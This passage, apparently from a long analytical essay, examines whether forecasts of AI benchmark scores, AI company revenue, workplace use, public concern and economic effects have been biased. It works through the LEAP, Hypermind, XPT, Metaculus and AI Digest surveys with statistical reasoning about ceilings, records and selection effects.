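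Laboratories also stop reporting some benchmarks once models score near the maximum, which can push the apparent bias the other way. Suppose forecasters predicted 70% on each of ten benchmarks. Models score 95% on five, which laboratories then stop reporting, and 65% on the other five. A researcher who uses only the benchmarks still in use finds that scores were on average 5 points below the forecasts and concludes that the forecasters expected too much. Across all ten, scores were on average 10 points above the forecasts.

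LEAP's question about FrontierMath, Epoch AI's benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, has rules against this. When Murphy and colleagues wrote the question, the best model solved 19% of the problems and Epoch AI was adding a fourth, harder tier. They limited the question to the original three tiers. If Epoch AI changes those problems, the Institute will pay to test new models on the old version. If nobody has reported a score for a year because models have passed 90%, the Institute will consult at least three outside experts to settle the question. It can also adjust or reject a score if models have seen the problems in training.

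### Ceilings and records

Reasonable forecasts of high scores can look too optimistic because a score out of 100 can't go above 100. Suppose there is a 60% chance that models will solve every problem on a benchmark by next year and a 40% chance that they will get stuck at 50. A forecaster who gives the median, 100, will be right in 60% of cases and 50 points too high in the rest, which is 20 points too high on average. Similarly, median forecasts of low scores can look too pessimistic because scores can't go below 0.

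A test's ceiling also hides how wrong a forecast was. If a forecaster predicts 90% and the score is 100%, the forecast is 10 points too low, whether models barely solved the last problem or could have solved problems ten times harder. Measuring errors in log odds helps below the ceiling, because a rise from 90% to 99% counts for much more than a rise from 50% to 59%, but at 100% the only solution is a harder test.

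The time horizon has no ceiling, but questions about it usually ask for a record. LEAP asked for the longest time horizon that any model would reach, and its FrontierMath question also asked for the highest score. The best of many results is usually well above a typical one. Suppose five laboratories will each produce a model whose score follows a bell curve with an average of 60 and a standard deviation of 10. The best of the five will score about 72 on average, and with ten laboratories the best will score about 75, although no laboratory has become any better. A forecaster who predicted 60 for each laboratory was unbiased, and a researcher who compares that forecast with the record will wrongly find an error of 12 or 15 points. (If the question did ask for the record, a forecast of 60 was simply a bad forecast.)

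Luck in testing raises records too. If ten models are equally good and each test result has a random error with a standard deviation of 3 points, the best result will be about 4.6 points too high on average.

Forecasts of a record are also subject to the surprisingly-early bias, because a record can only rise. In LEAP's spring 2026 survey, the median member of the public predicted that the longest time horizon would be 3 hours by the end of the year. METR's result for Mythos showed in May that this was too low, but no forecast could be shown to be too high until the end of December.

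### Choosing forecasts in hindsight

Suppose forecasters give 200 AI achievements a 5% chance each and are perfectly calibrated. Ten of the achievements will happen. Anyone can then write an article about ten things AI did that forecasters had thought very unlikely. A sceptic could do the same with 200 achievements that had a 95% chance, by writing about the ten that didn't happen.

Studying only the most surprising outcomes can make good forecasts look biased, even when the researcher isn't trying to support a particular conclusion. In the earlier example of a benchmark score that is usually 40 and occasionally 90, the best forecast is always 45. A researcher who studies only the breakthrough years, perhaps because they interest people more, will find an error of +45 every time. Grouping forecasts by something people knew in advance, such as the benchmark's age, is safer.

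The choice of date matters too. If a forecast keeps changing, as Metaculus's community prediction does, a critic can pick the day it was furthest from the truth, and a defender can pick the day before the event. Researchers avoid these problems by choosing the questions and the forecast date before they see the outcomes, then grading every question.

### The dispute over LEAP's progress scenarios

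Grading everything requires questions worded so that someone can check the answers. LEAP's first survey described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI can write a prize-winning novel and do years of research in weeks or less. In November 2025, Murphy and colleagues reported 23% as the chance of this scenario, but the question was about panelists' votes, as the first section explained.

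A forum user, Yarrow Bouchard, noticed the problem, and titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, worked out why it mattered. According to titotal, the report had mixed up three questions:

- What is the probability that progress will be rapid?
- What is the probability that "rapid" will be the panel's most common choice?
- What percentage of the panel will choose "rapid"?

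The survey asked what percentage of the panel would choose "rapid". The main text described the answers as probabilities of rapid progress, and a footnote described the question as being about the panel's most common choice. One expert can have a different answer to each of these three questions. In titotal's example, an expert thinks there is a 23% chance of rapid progress, a 90% chance that the panel will recognise it if it happens, and a 20% chance that the panel will choose "rapid" even if it doesn't. The probability that the panel chooses "rapid" is then 0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2 ≈ 36%.

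The best answer to the percentage question also depends on the scoring. Suppose the expert expects 60% of panelists to choose "rapid" if progress is rapid and 20% if it is not. LEAP penalises the squared error, so the best answer is the average of these two figures weighted by the probability of each case, about 29%. If LEAP penalised the absolute error, the best answer would be 20%, the share in the more likely case.

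Few people do such calculations in the middle of a survey. The question was three and a half pages long, mostly descriptions of the scenarios, and at least one superforecaster later admitted to misreading it. Nobody knows how many others gave their own probability of rapid progress instead, so titotal concluded that the results of this question will always be hard to interpret. Bouchard also objected that the slow scenario was already ambitious, since it included household robots that can load a dishwasher in some homes. Metaculus forecasters didn't expect a reliable general household robot until 2032. Panelists had to choose the scenario that matched best, so a vote for "slow" in 2030 could mean that AI had progressed as described or had barely progressed.

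The Institute corrected the report's wording but defended the idea behind the question. People may disagree in 2030 about whether progress was rapid, which would make a direct forecast impossible to score, so the question asks for a forecast of votes, which can be counted. Ezra Karger, a co-author of the report, added that the question is useful even for someone who will call progress rapid whatever happens, because he still has to predict what his peers will say. Murphy, another co-author, argued that more scenarios would have made the survey longer and the answers worse. Karger also said that several pieces of evidence supported each of the report's main findings, and titotal agreed that one flawed question out of 18 did not overturn them.

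The Institute can score the answer, but it isn't a clean test of beliefs about AI. If experts predict that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid" and 60% do, they may have underestimated AI or misjudged how their colleagues would use the word. titotal recommends asking people directly for their own probability, even though nobody can score it, and adding separate, scorable questions about the panel's vote.

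*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) used nearly the same scenarios as LEAP but asked for the probability that each would be the panel's most common choice. Participants were told to allow for both uncertainty about AI and disagreement among the experts. The average AI expert gave the "rapid" scenario 16% and the average economist gave it 14%. Both figures are lower than LEAP's 23%, but the participants were different, so the new wording may not be the reason.

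## Have forecasters underestimated progress on AI benchmarks?

Since 2021, forecasters have usually underestimated AI's scores on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and coding, sometimes by a huge margin. But a small number of events caused most of these errors, and a few forecasts were too high.

### The first contest, 2021 to 2022

In August 2021, Berkeley professor Jacob Steinhardt's research group launched a contest on Hypermind, a platform that pays professional forecasters for accuracy. It covered four benchmarks, with $5,000 in prizes for each. Forecasters gave probability distributions for the best score any AI would have reached by June 30 in 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. Steinhardt's *AI forecasting one year in* (2022) compares the first year's forecasts with the results.

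| Benchmark | Task | Forecast for June 2022 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Problems from mathematics contests | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | Multiple-choice exams, from high school to postgraduate level | 57.1% | 68% |
| Something Something v2 | Recognising actions in short videos | 73.0% | Somewhat higher |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 | Classifying images altered to fool the AI | 70.4% | Somewhat lower |

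AI scored 37.6 points higher than forecast on MATH and about 11 points higher on MMLU. Both results were far into the upper tails of the forecasters' distributions, while results on the other two benchmarks were in a range forecasters had considered plausible. When the contest opened, the best score on MATH was 6.9%, and the forecasters expected AI to pass 50% only by June 2025. Steinhardt had thought even that surprisingly fast.

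The MATH error was so large partly because of timing. On June 30, 2022, the day of the deadline, Google released the result of a model called Minerva, which raised the record from about 7% to 50.3%. If the result had come out a day later, the 12.7% forecast would have been nearly 6 points too high. The timing doesn't explain the errors in the forecasts for later years. The forecasters had expected just over 50% in June 2025, but AI had already reached 69.6% by June 2023.

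Hypermind's software may also have made the forecasts look worse, because it limited how wide a distribution people could enter. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, thought there was a 40% chance that a wider distribution would have put the MMLU result inside Lifland's 90% interval. On MATH, Lifland was 90% sure the result would still have been above the 95th percentile. Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a good track record, to predict the 2026 MATH score using software without this limit. Minerva's 2022 score was already at about the group's 75th percentile for 2026.

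Steinhardt guessed that the typical machine-learning researcher would have done even worse than the paid forecasters. Researchers had not recorded forecasts, so he based this on remarks such as one person's comment that MATH was a pointless dataset because it was so far beyond what AI could do. The next year, some researchers made formal forecasts and did fairly well.

### The second round, 2022 to 2023

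Steinhardt published personal forecasts for June 2023 on July 17, 2022, just after the first results came in. Steinhardt's *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) compares them with Metaculus's community forecast from the same day and with Hypermind's forecasts, which closed four weeks later.

The MATH record in June 2023 was 69.6%, at the 41st percentile of Steinhardt's distribution, so his forecast was slightly too high. The MMLU record was at the 66th percentile, so his MMLU forecast was too low. The Metaculus forecasts were similar but a little more optimistic, and Steinhardt judged them slightly better overall. On Hypermind, the MMLU result again fell far outside the forecast distribution, but the MATH result fell within a narrow distribution.

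Some of Hypermind's MMLU error was avoidable. In July 2022, Steinhardt publicly pointed out that Hypermind's median forecast was 72.5%, although combining two existing models would already have given 74.2%. One participant suspected that showing the current score on Hypermind led ill-informed forecasters to predict values closer to it. But nobody could have predicted the whole error from public information. The same participant had refused to forecast MMLU because they had learned the result of OpenAI's GPT-4, which set the 2023 record, many months before the public did.

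Whether Steinhardt's forecast for MATH was too high or too low also depended on which methods the rules allowed. The paper that set the 69.6% record included another method that added about 10 points, but the rules excluded its training data. If that method had counted, Steinhardt's slight overestimate would probably have been an underestimate. By August 2023 another group had reached 84.3% by letting GPT-4 write and run code, which the rules also excluded because human contestants don't get calculators.

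Steinhardt published reasons along with the forecasts, so it was possible to check whether the forecasts were right by luck. For MATH, Steinhardt listed several possible sources of improvement, such as larger models and better step-by-step reasoning, and expected only some of them to work out, but most did. Steinhardt also forgot that larger models usually train on more data, which raises their scores further. These mistakes were partly offset by another, which was not considering that the record-holding model might train on much less mathematical text than Minerva had.

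Steinhardt ranked Metaculus and the personal forecasts about equal, followed by the XPT's AI experts, then the XPT's superforecasters, then Hypermind. The ranking rests on only two benchmarks. Because the XPT had asked about 2024 and 2030 but not 2023, Steinhardt used Metaculus's newer forecasts for 2024 as a stand-in for the outcome. These implied a 25% chance that the MATH score would exceed the superforecasters' 95th percentile and a 15% chance that it would exceed the experts'. For MMLU, the chances were 50% and 30%.

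### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares outcomes with forecasts that 169 experts and superforecasters made between June and October 2022. The forecasts covered 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, and 38 of these had answers by mid-2025. Four of the 38 were about AI test results, and the report gives the probability that each group had given to the actual outcome. The tests include QuALITY, which measures whether an AI can answer questions about long texts, and the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading mathematics contest for high-school students.

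| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The probabilities for the three benchmarks are most naturally read as the chance of a score at least as high as the actual one, because any exact score has a probability near zero. If a forecaster's distributions are right, these chances should be spread evenly between 0 and 1, like the percentiles of outcomes. If the three questions are also independent, the probability that the chances add up to *s* or less is *s*³/6 when *s* is at most 1. The superforecasters' chances add up to 0.366, and a total that low would occur by luck only about 0.8% of the time. The experts' chances add up to 0.899, and a total that low would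 occur about 12% of the time.

The three scores weren't independent, though, since better language models raised all of them. In the extreme case, where a single surprise explains all three, the evidence is only as strong as one outcome that superforecasters gave a 12% chance and experts a 30% chance. The superforecasters probably underestimated AI progress, but bad luck is a reasonable explanation for the experts' errors.

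The calculation leaves out the Olympiad question to avoid a bias toward events that happen surprisingly early. The tournament asked in which year AI would win gold, so if AI hadn't won early, the question would still be open and wouldn't be among the 38 resolved questions. The experts' forecast of 8.6% and the superforecasters' forecast of 2.3% were still misses.

In the first stage of the tournament, the superforecasters' 95th percentile for the MATH score in 2024 was only 55%, barely above the 50.3% that Minerva reached the same summer they made the forecast. They later raised their forecasts, and one participant cited Steinhardt's contest as a reason not to underestimate progress again, but the revised forecasts were still too low.

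Over all 38 questions, the experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups was 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be luck. The experts' advantage on the AI questions disappeared overall partly because they also expected faster progress than the superforecasters on climate technology, where progress was slow. The experts' median forecast for the 2024 price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 per kilogram and the superforecasters' was $4.50, but the actual price was $7.50. Both groups also expected machines to capture at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines actually did. So these forecasters weren't pessimistic about technology in general, and the experts' better results on AI may partly reflect a habit of expecting faster change everywhere.

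Individual forecasters in both groups did not beat simple rules that assume no change or extend the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that such rules do well here because many of the questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of all forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but it still did not beat trend extrapolation. Forecasters' accuracy on these questions had no clear relationship with how likely they thought a long-run catastrophe was.

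### LEAP's forecasts of mathematics

LEAP's first survey asked its panel, which has 339 experts, to predict the best score on the first three tiers of FrontierMath, when the record was 19%. Murphy and colleagues report the median predictions of experts and the public, and say that superforecasters' predictions were similar to the experts'. The outcomes come from Todd (2026), *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*.

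| Forecast for the end of | Experts | Public | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 31% | 27% | 40% |
| 2027 | 55% | 38% | At least 94% |
| 2030 | 75% | 50% | At least 94% |

Only the 2025 forecasts have reached their deadline. The actual score was 40%, which was 9 points above the experts' forecast and 13 points above the public's. The median expert had given a 25% chance of a score above 41.3%, so the result was fairly ordinary by the experts' forecasts, but it was above the public's 75th percentile of 35%.

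The forecasts missed the 94% score from September 2026 by much more, but comparing it directly with the forecasts for 2027 and 2030 would introduce the surprisingly-early bias. It is fairer to draw a straight line between the experts' forecasts for the end of 2025 and the end of 2027, which gives a median of about 40% and a 75th percentile of about 52% for September 2026. The actual score was about 54 points above that median.

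Panelists who gave high forecasts mentioned that scores on MATH had risen from 7% in 2021 to 72% in 2023. Those who gave low forecasts often thought the fastest progress was over and scores would level off. One mathematician doubted that language models would ever be good at complex mathematics.

Todd, who was on the panel, forecast higher scores than most and was still too low. One reason Todd gives is a failure to think about scores on the right scale. In log odds, a rise from 2% to 4% is a gain of 0.71, a rise from 10% to 20% is a similar gain of 0.81, and a rise from 10% to 12% is a gain of only 0.20. So even if progress is steady in log odds, a score that has just gone from 2% to 4% may soon rise by 10 points.

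Extending the recent trend in log odds would have helped, but not enough, because progress on FrontierMath sped up. Between April and December 2025, the record score rose from 19% to 40%, a gain of about 1.05 in log odds. The same pace for another nine months would have led to a score of about 67% in September 2026. The actual gain over those nine months was about 3.2, three times the earlier gain.

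### LEAP's forecasts of coding

LiveCodeBench Pro contains problems from programming contests, and its makers keep adding new ones so that models are less likely to have seen them in training. According to *LiveCodeBench Pro*, the best model without tools initially solved 53% of the medium problems and none of the hard ones. Between November 20 and December 20, 2025, LEAP asked its panel to predict the best score on the hard problems. The median expert forecast 14% for 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030.

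OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. The Forecasting Research Institute says the question will therefore resolve at 33% or higher, which makes the error for 2026 at least +19 points. Todd, who had forecast 23% for the end of 2026, puts the record at 53% by the end of 2025.

A reader of the institute's article pointed out that the hard set had only 15 problems, so each one is worth 6.7 percentage points. The median forecast of 14% for 2026 amounts to about two solved problems, and GPT-5.2 solved five. A model that solves five out of 15 could have a true success rate between about 12% and 62%.

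The reader also noticed that when the survey opened, four models had each solved one problem, and together they had solved three different problems. GPT-5.2 added only two that none of them had solved. Using the best single model's score therefore understated what AI could already do and overstated its later improvement.

### How many separate surprises?

These rounds produced more than a dozen errors, but far fewer independent ones. Both 2023 records relied on GPT-4, because the team that set the MATH record did so by training that model further. Steinhardt's ranking and the institute's accuracy report are based on the same XPT forecasts, so they aren't independent evidence that experts beat superforecasters on AI.

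The forecasts cover about four periods: mid-2021 to mid-2022, mid-2022 to 2024, 2025, and 2026 so far. If errors within a period have a correlation of 0.5, as in the earlier example, each period provides at most the equivalent of two independent observations, however many benchmarks it includes, for a total of at most eight. If forecasters were equally likely to guess too high or too low in each period, they would guess too low in all four about 6% of the time. The direction of the errors is therefore weak evidence of bias by itself, and most of the case for bias comes from how large some of the errors were.

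Forecasters have also overestimated progress on some benchmarks. They were too optimistic about adversarial images in 2022, and Steinhardt was slightly too optimistic about MATH in 2023. The clearest example comes from an early version of Metaculus' *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?* (2024), where the median of 15 forecasters was 65.7%. The result was about 41%, roughly 25 points lower and well below their 25th percentile of 52%. Epoch AI reports that a survey by the website AI Digest had a median forecast of 40% for the same benchmark and date, which was almost exactly right.

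The errors look less balanced when measured in time. AI passed the Metaculus forecasters' 65.7% before the end of September 2026, so their forecast was less than nine months too early. The median LEAP expert expected 75% at the end of 2030, and AI passed that score more than four years sooner.

Forecasters made their largest errors on tests where AI initially scored low. When they made their forecasts, the best score was 6.9% on MATH, one problem out of 15 on the hard coding set, and 19% on FrontierMath. These errors may not be typical of forecasts for easier benchmarks.

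## Are forecasts of AI's economic and social effects wrong in the same way?

Forecasts of AI's wider effects have missed in both directions. Recently, forecasters have greatly underestimated AI companies' revenue and greatly overestimated public worry about AI. They also expected little change in GDP and employment so far, which seems to have been right. Averaging errors like these can easily show no bias because they cancel out, as happened in an early analysis of Metaculus forecasts.

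### The Metaculus tournament

Open Philanthropy commissioned the tournament in 2019, with prize money and 111 questions about outcomes six months to more than six years ahead. Forecasts on the 69 questions with clear answers by June 2023 showed no bias when pooled, but did show bias when separated by question type (see the section on statistical tests).

| Type of question | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
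| Benchmarks | Best score on a text or image test | Better than forecast |
| Computing power | Total power of the world's 500 fastest supercomputers | Lower than forecast |
| Research papers | Number of new papers in one branch of machine learning | Lower than forecast |
| Economic indicators | Market value of certain technology companies | Slightly lower than forecast, within the range of chance |

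Errors in opposite directions can cancel out when questions are pooled. In an invented example, the outcomes of 34 benchmark questions are spread evenly between the 40th and 100th percentiles of the forecasts, and the outcomes of 34 questions about computing power and papers are spread evenly between the 0th and 60th. In each group, the largest gap between the actual and ideal cumulative distributions of percentiles is 40 points. With 34 questions, a gap of about 23 points is enough to reject good calibration, so both groups fail the test. Pooling all 68 questions shrinks the largest gap to about 7 points, well below the 16 or so needed to reject, so the forecasts pass.

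In a regression on the real data, the difference between benchmarks and each of the other three types would arise by chance less than 1% of the time, although a second check left some doubt about the difference for economic indicators. Both calculations treat the questions as independent, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is.

Open Philanthropy's analysis offers one reading of these results, that AI does surprisingly well on tests while its effects on the world lag behind, but gives reasons to doubt it. The fastest supercomputers mostly run scientific simulations, and some of the top ones don't have the graphics chips that AI uses. The number of papers that appear in six months may depend mainly on conference deadlines. The economic questions, which came closest to measuring a real-world effect, showed no clear bias. Most of the forecasts also came due before ChatGPT and GPT-4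 or very soon after, so they provide little evidence about the period in which large numbers of people have used AI.

The forecasts were not very good overall. About 70% of them scored better than an even spread of probability over the range of answers, but their average score was far below Metaculus's average for similar questions on other subjects. The questions may have been harder than usual, or the prize money may not have attracted much effort.

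### The AI Digest survey

A more recent survey covers more important effects. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) reports 421 people's forecasts, made between November 30, 2024 and January 20, 2025, of where AI would be at the end of 2025. The survey recruited mostly through social media and the newsletter of AI Digest, a website that explains AI. Respondents expected unusually fast progress, and half expected HLMI by 2030, although the survey's definition covered only cognitive tasks.

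Epoch AI compared the forecasts with the outcomes. In the table, annualised revenue is the latest month's revenue multiplied by 12, and the risk levels are OpenAI's ratings of its own models under its safety framework.

| Question | Level when asked | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks, where 1 matches a strong human solution) | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
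| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking contests for professionals) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (everyday computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2%, then 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Cybersecurity risk rises from low to medium | Low | 60% chance | Yes |
| Chemical, biological and nuclear risk rises from medium to high | Medium | 30% chance | Yes |
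| Persuasion risk rises from medium to high | Medium | 40% chance | OpenAI dropped the category |
| Autonomy risk rises from low to medium | Low | 65% chance | Yes |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's most important problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

The four benchmarks scored in percentages have errors of −7.1, +20, +12.6 and +0.7 points. Their average is 6.6 points and their standard deviation is 12.1, so the standard error is 12.1/√4 ≈ 6.0 and

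t = 6.6 / 6.0 ≈ 1.1.

An unbiased forecaster would get a t-statistic at least this far from zero about 36% of the time. With only four errors that vary this much, the average error would have to reach about 19 points to be significant at the usual 5% level. Measuring the errors in log odds gives a smaller t-statistic, about 0.8. These scores therefore don't establish a bias, though a large one is still possible.

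Some of the individual errors come more from the survey's starting figures than from respondents' views of AI. The organisers told respondents that the best Cybench score was 35%, not knowing that a US government institute had already measured 45% with OpenAI's o1 model. The forecast of 62% amounts to a gain of 1.11 in log odds. The same gain from 45% would have led to a forecast of about 71% and halved the error. On SWE-bench Verified, some respondents started from a figure that was too high. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced a score of 71.7% for its o3 model, but o3 had been allowed five attempts at each problem and the rules allowed one.

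The FrontierMath forecast looks almost perfect because two errors cancelled out. The median among people who answered before the o3 announcement was below 24%, at least 16 points too low. After o3 scored 24%, people raised their forecasts and overshot somewhat. The overall median of 40% depended on how many people happened to answer before the news rather than after.

Forecasts of risk levels are harder to judge. All three questions that got an answer resolved yes, and if they were independent, the forecasters' probabilities imply only a 12% chance of that. The median forecasts have an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 for answering 50% every time. Most of that error comes from the question about chemical, biological and nuclear risk, where the forecast was 30%. Without it, the average is a respectable 0.14. OpenAI replaced its framework in April 2025, and in May Binksmith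 and colleagues planned to leave that question unresolved. The question also concerned what OpenAI would report about its models, so not every answer was a forecast about AI. Some respondents thought the company would be reluctant to report a higher risk, while others doubted that models could give real help to people without much training in biology.

### Were people with short timelines more accurate?

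Epoch AI found that respondents who expected HLMI by 2030 forecast benchmark scores about as accurately as those who expected it later. The first group had an average score of −0.014 and the second +0.059, where higher is better, and a gap at least this large would arise by chance about 39% of the time. If benchmark scores tracked progress towards HLMI, one might expect the people who were right about its date to forecast the scores better.

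One year of benchmark scores hardly helps to decide between early and late forecasts of HLMI. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* notes that one could naively conclude that HLMI is on track for 2030, because the typical respondent expected it around then and was about right on benchmarks. But people who expected HLMI much later predicted the benchmarks just as well, so the same argument would support their dates too.

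### Revenue

The survey's forecasts were furthest off on revenue. Respondents could give a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. Only 58% of the revenue ranges contained the outcome, compared with an average of 80% on the other six questions that allowed ranges.

The starting figure of $4.7 billion was already out of date when the survey opened at the end of November, because it included a figure of $3.6 billion for OpenAI from August 2024. Epoch AI puts the combined revenue at the end of 2024 at about $6.4 billion. Respondents' median forecast was 3.4 times the starting figure, and the same multiple of $6.4 billion is about $21.8 billion. Correcting the starting figure therefore removes $5.8 billion of the $14.4 billion error. The remaining $8.6 billion arose because revenue grew 4.75-fold, much faster than respondents expected.

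Respondents could have noticed the problem from the survey itself, which gave the date of each revenue figure. OpenAI's had risen from $1.6 billion in December 2023 to $3.6 billion in August 2024, a factor of 2.25 in eight months, or 1.5 every four months. Extending that trend to December 2024 gives $5.4 billion, close to the actual $5.5 billion. The survey also included OpenAI's own projection that it would earn $11.6 billion over the whole of 2025. If OpenAI started the year at $5.4 billion and grew at a steady rate, it would have to be earning about $21 billion a year by December to reach that total. The median forecast for all three companies together was only $16 billion. OpenAI's projection was much more accurate than the respondents' forecasts, though forecasters might reasonably distrust a company's projections of its own sales.

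Some people may have mistaken annualised revenue for the year's total, which would have lowered their answers. Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher who came third in the survey, admits to this mistake on the blog Planned Obsolescence. Cotra had forecast $17 billion, close to the total for 2025, but concluded that the confusion probably didn't matter, because Cotra had multiplied an annualised starting figure by a growth rate. Of the 33 written explanations Epoch AI read, nine clearly referred to annualised revenue and only two to the full year.

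Other forecasters also underestimated AI companies' revenue. In February 2025, nine people answered Metaculus' *What will be the sum of OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI's publicly reported annualized revenues* (2025). The outcome was above both their median of $18.2 billion and their 75th percentile of $26.2 billion. Palazzolo and Efrati report in *It's Time to Take Anthropic and OpenAI's Wild Revenue Projections Seriously* that Anthropic was also on course to easily pass its own main projection of about $2 billion for 2025.

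AI revenue continued to outpace forecasts in 2026. According to *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026), OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue rose from $30 billion at the start of the year to $105 billion in August. Todd reports that superforecasters had expected $90 billion at the end of the year. That forecast isn't settled, because revenue can fall, but it would have to drop by about 14% for the forecast to come true. *AI 2027*, a scenario that many readers considered extreme, had the largest AI company at $38 billion in annualised revenue in September 2026, when Anthropic was at around $65 billion. The Verge reports that attendees at an AI conference gave a median forecast of $30 billion for OpenAI at the end of 2026, but OpenAI was above $40 billion by August.

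Most of the 2026 surprise comes from Anthropic, which grew from $9 billion to $65 billion by the end of July and accounts for about three-quarters of the combined increase. Epoch AI cites investor reports that Anthropic had planned to grow 4-fold or less in 2026, but it had already grown 7-fold. OpenAI had roughly doubled, close to the 2.2-fold growth it had budgeted for. You and Bye think the growth may have come from AI coding agents becoming good enough to be widely useful in late 2025. If so, the forecasts that were too low in 2026 all missed the same event, so they are weaker evidence of bias than the same number of independent errors would be.

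When customers buy AI through a cloud provider, Anthropic counts everything they pay as revenue, while OpenAI counts only its own share. This exaggerates Anthropic's lead over OpenAI, but it doesn't affect the scoring of questions about reported revenue.

Not every revenue forecast was too low. Todd's median forecast for the end of 2026 was $225 billion, which Todd thinks may prove too high. Growth may also be slowing. The two companies' combined revenue nearly doubled in the first three months of 2026 and then took about four months to double again, although You and Bye warn that the dates and figures are too uncertain to take this literally.

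### Use at work

LEAP asked what share of American work hours would involve help from generative AI. Manifold's *Share of US work hours assisted by AI in 2030?* lists the experts' median forecasts as 4% for 2025, 8% for 2027 and 18% for 2030. The public expected 10% for 2030. Todd puts the actual figure at 5.7% at the end of 2025, 1.7 percentage points above the experts' forecast, so AI again seems to have exceeded expectations.

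But here the direction of the error depends on the starting figure. Murphy and colleagues explain that panelists saw an estimate of 2% for 2024, taken from an early version of an economics paper. A later version gave a range from 1.6% to 6.6%, and the midpoint, 4.1%, became the new estimate. The experts expected the share to double, from 2% to 4%, but it rose by only about 40%, from 4.1% to 5.7%. If they had seen the newer estimate and still expected a doubling, they would have forecast 8.2%, which is 2.5 points too high. If they had instead added the same 2 points, they would have forecast 6.1%, still slightly too high. So the experts seem to have underestimated how much people already used AI at work and overestimated how fast this would grow.

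The 2030 forecast still looks plausible. The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?*, from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, puts the share at 6.3% in the second quarter of 2026. Between late 2024 and then, the share grew by about 28% a year. If that rate continued, it would reach about 19% at the end of 2030, close to the experts' 18%. But if the share keeps rising by the same number of points each year, it will be only about 12%, nearer to the public's forecast. A year and a half of data can't distinguish the two. (The figures come from workers' own reports of how they use AI, so they are approximate anyway.)

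### Public concern

Respondents to the AI Digest survey expected the share of Americans who name technology as the country's top problem to rise from about 0.4% to 2%, but it rose to only about 0.6%. A rise to 2% would have been a big change in public opinion, because that share was then typical for problems like crime and education. Some respondents had expected job losses and safety worries to push the share above 5%.

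The wording of the poll may explain part of the error. Gallup asks an open question about the most important problem and files some answers under "advancement of computers/technology", so someone who fears losing a job to AI might answer "unemployment" and not be counted there. Epoch AI also suspects that many forecasters picked a round number like 1% or 2%. But the numbers they picked were several times higher than the current figure, and Epoch AI compares this to technologists' habit of overestimating how much their technology matters to other people.

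### GDP and employment

In March 2025 Todd, like most forecasters, predicted that most of the economy would carry on as normal for a while, and in October 2026 Todd found no large effects on GDP or employment. The correct forecast is only weak evidence that these forecasters understand AI's economic effects. New technologies rarely change national statistics within 18 months, so someone who had never thought about AI would probably have made the same forecast.

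Longer-range forecasts also show modest effects. *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (Arnon, 2025) estimates that AI will make American GDP 1.5% larger by 2035. That averages about 0.15 percentage points a year, far too little to distinguish from ordinary fluctuations in growth in 2026.

Karger and colleagues surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 highly accurate forecasters and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. The median respondent in every group expected annual GDP growth of 2.5% by 2030, against a typical official forecast of 2.0%. Experts expect about 4% if AI progress is rapid. HCAMag's *A.I. could push 10 million Americans out of the work force* reports that the study's median economist expects the share of adults who work or look for work to fall from 62.6% to 61% by 2030, partly because the population is ageing.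 Even once the outcomes are known, researchers will find it hard to tell whether a forecaster misjudged AI or something else, such as immigration or interest rates.

### Does AI get better at tests faster than it gets useful?

Many people think AI will tend to beat forecasts on benchmarks and fall short of them everywhere else. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued that models become more impressive as fast as people with short timelines predict, but more useful only as fast as people with long timelines predict. Epoch AI thinks the AI Digest survey largely supports this, with revenue as a possible exception.

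Revenue is a big exception. Even a group that expected HLMI by 2030 forecast far too little revenue, and customers don't usually pay five times as much for something that isn't getting more useful to them. Cotra's record also goes against the usual view, because Cotra was somewhat too optimistic about most benchmarks and much too pessimistic about revenue.

AI revenue can greatly surprise forecasters while AI's effects on ordinary work arrive slowly. In 2025, the leading AI companies' revenue grew more than fourfold, while the share of American work hours that involve AI rose by about 40%. Programmers who hand whole projects to coding agents can spend a great deal, and an agent that works alone overnight adds to revenue without adding to any worker's assisted hours. By mid-2026, 39% of employed Americans had used generative AI for work in the past week, but it helped with only 6.3% of work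 hours.

Revenue is also a poor measure of usefulness. Some customers may be paying for experiments they will later abandon, while other people get a lot of value for free. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) estimates that American consumers got $172 billion a year more in value from generative AI than they paid for it, up from $112 billion the year before. GDP doesn't count most of this surplus.

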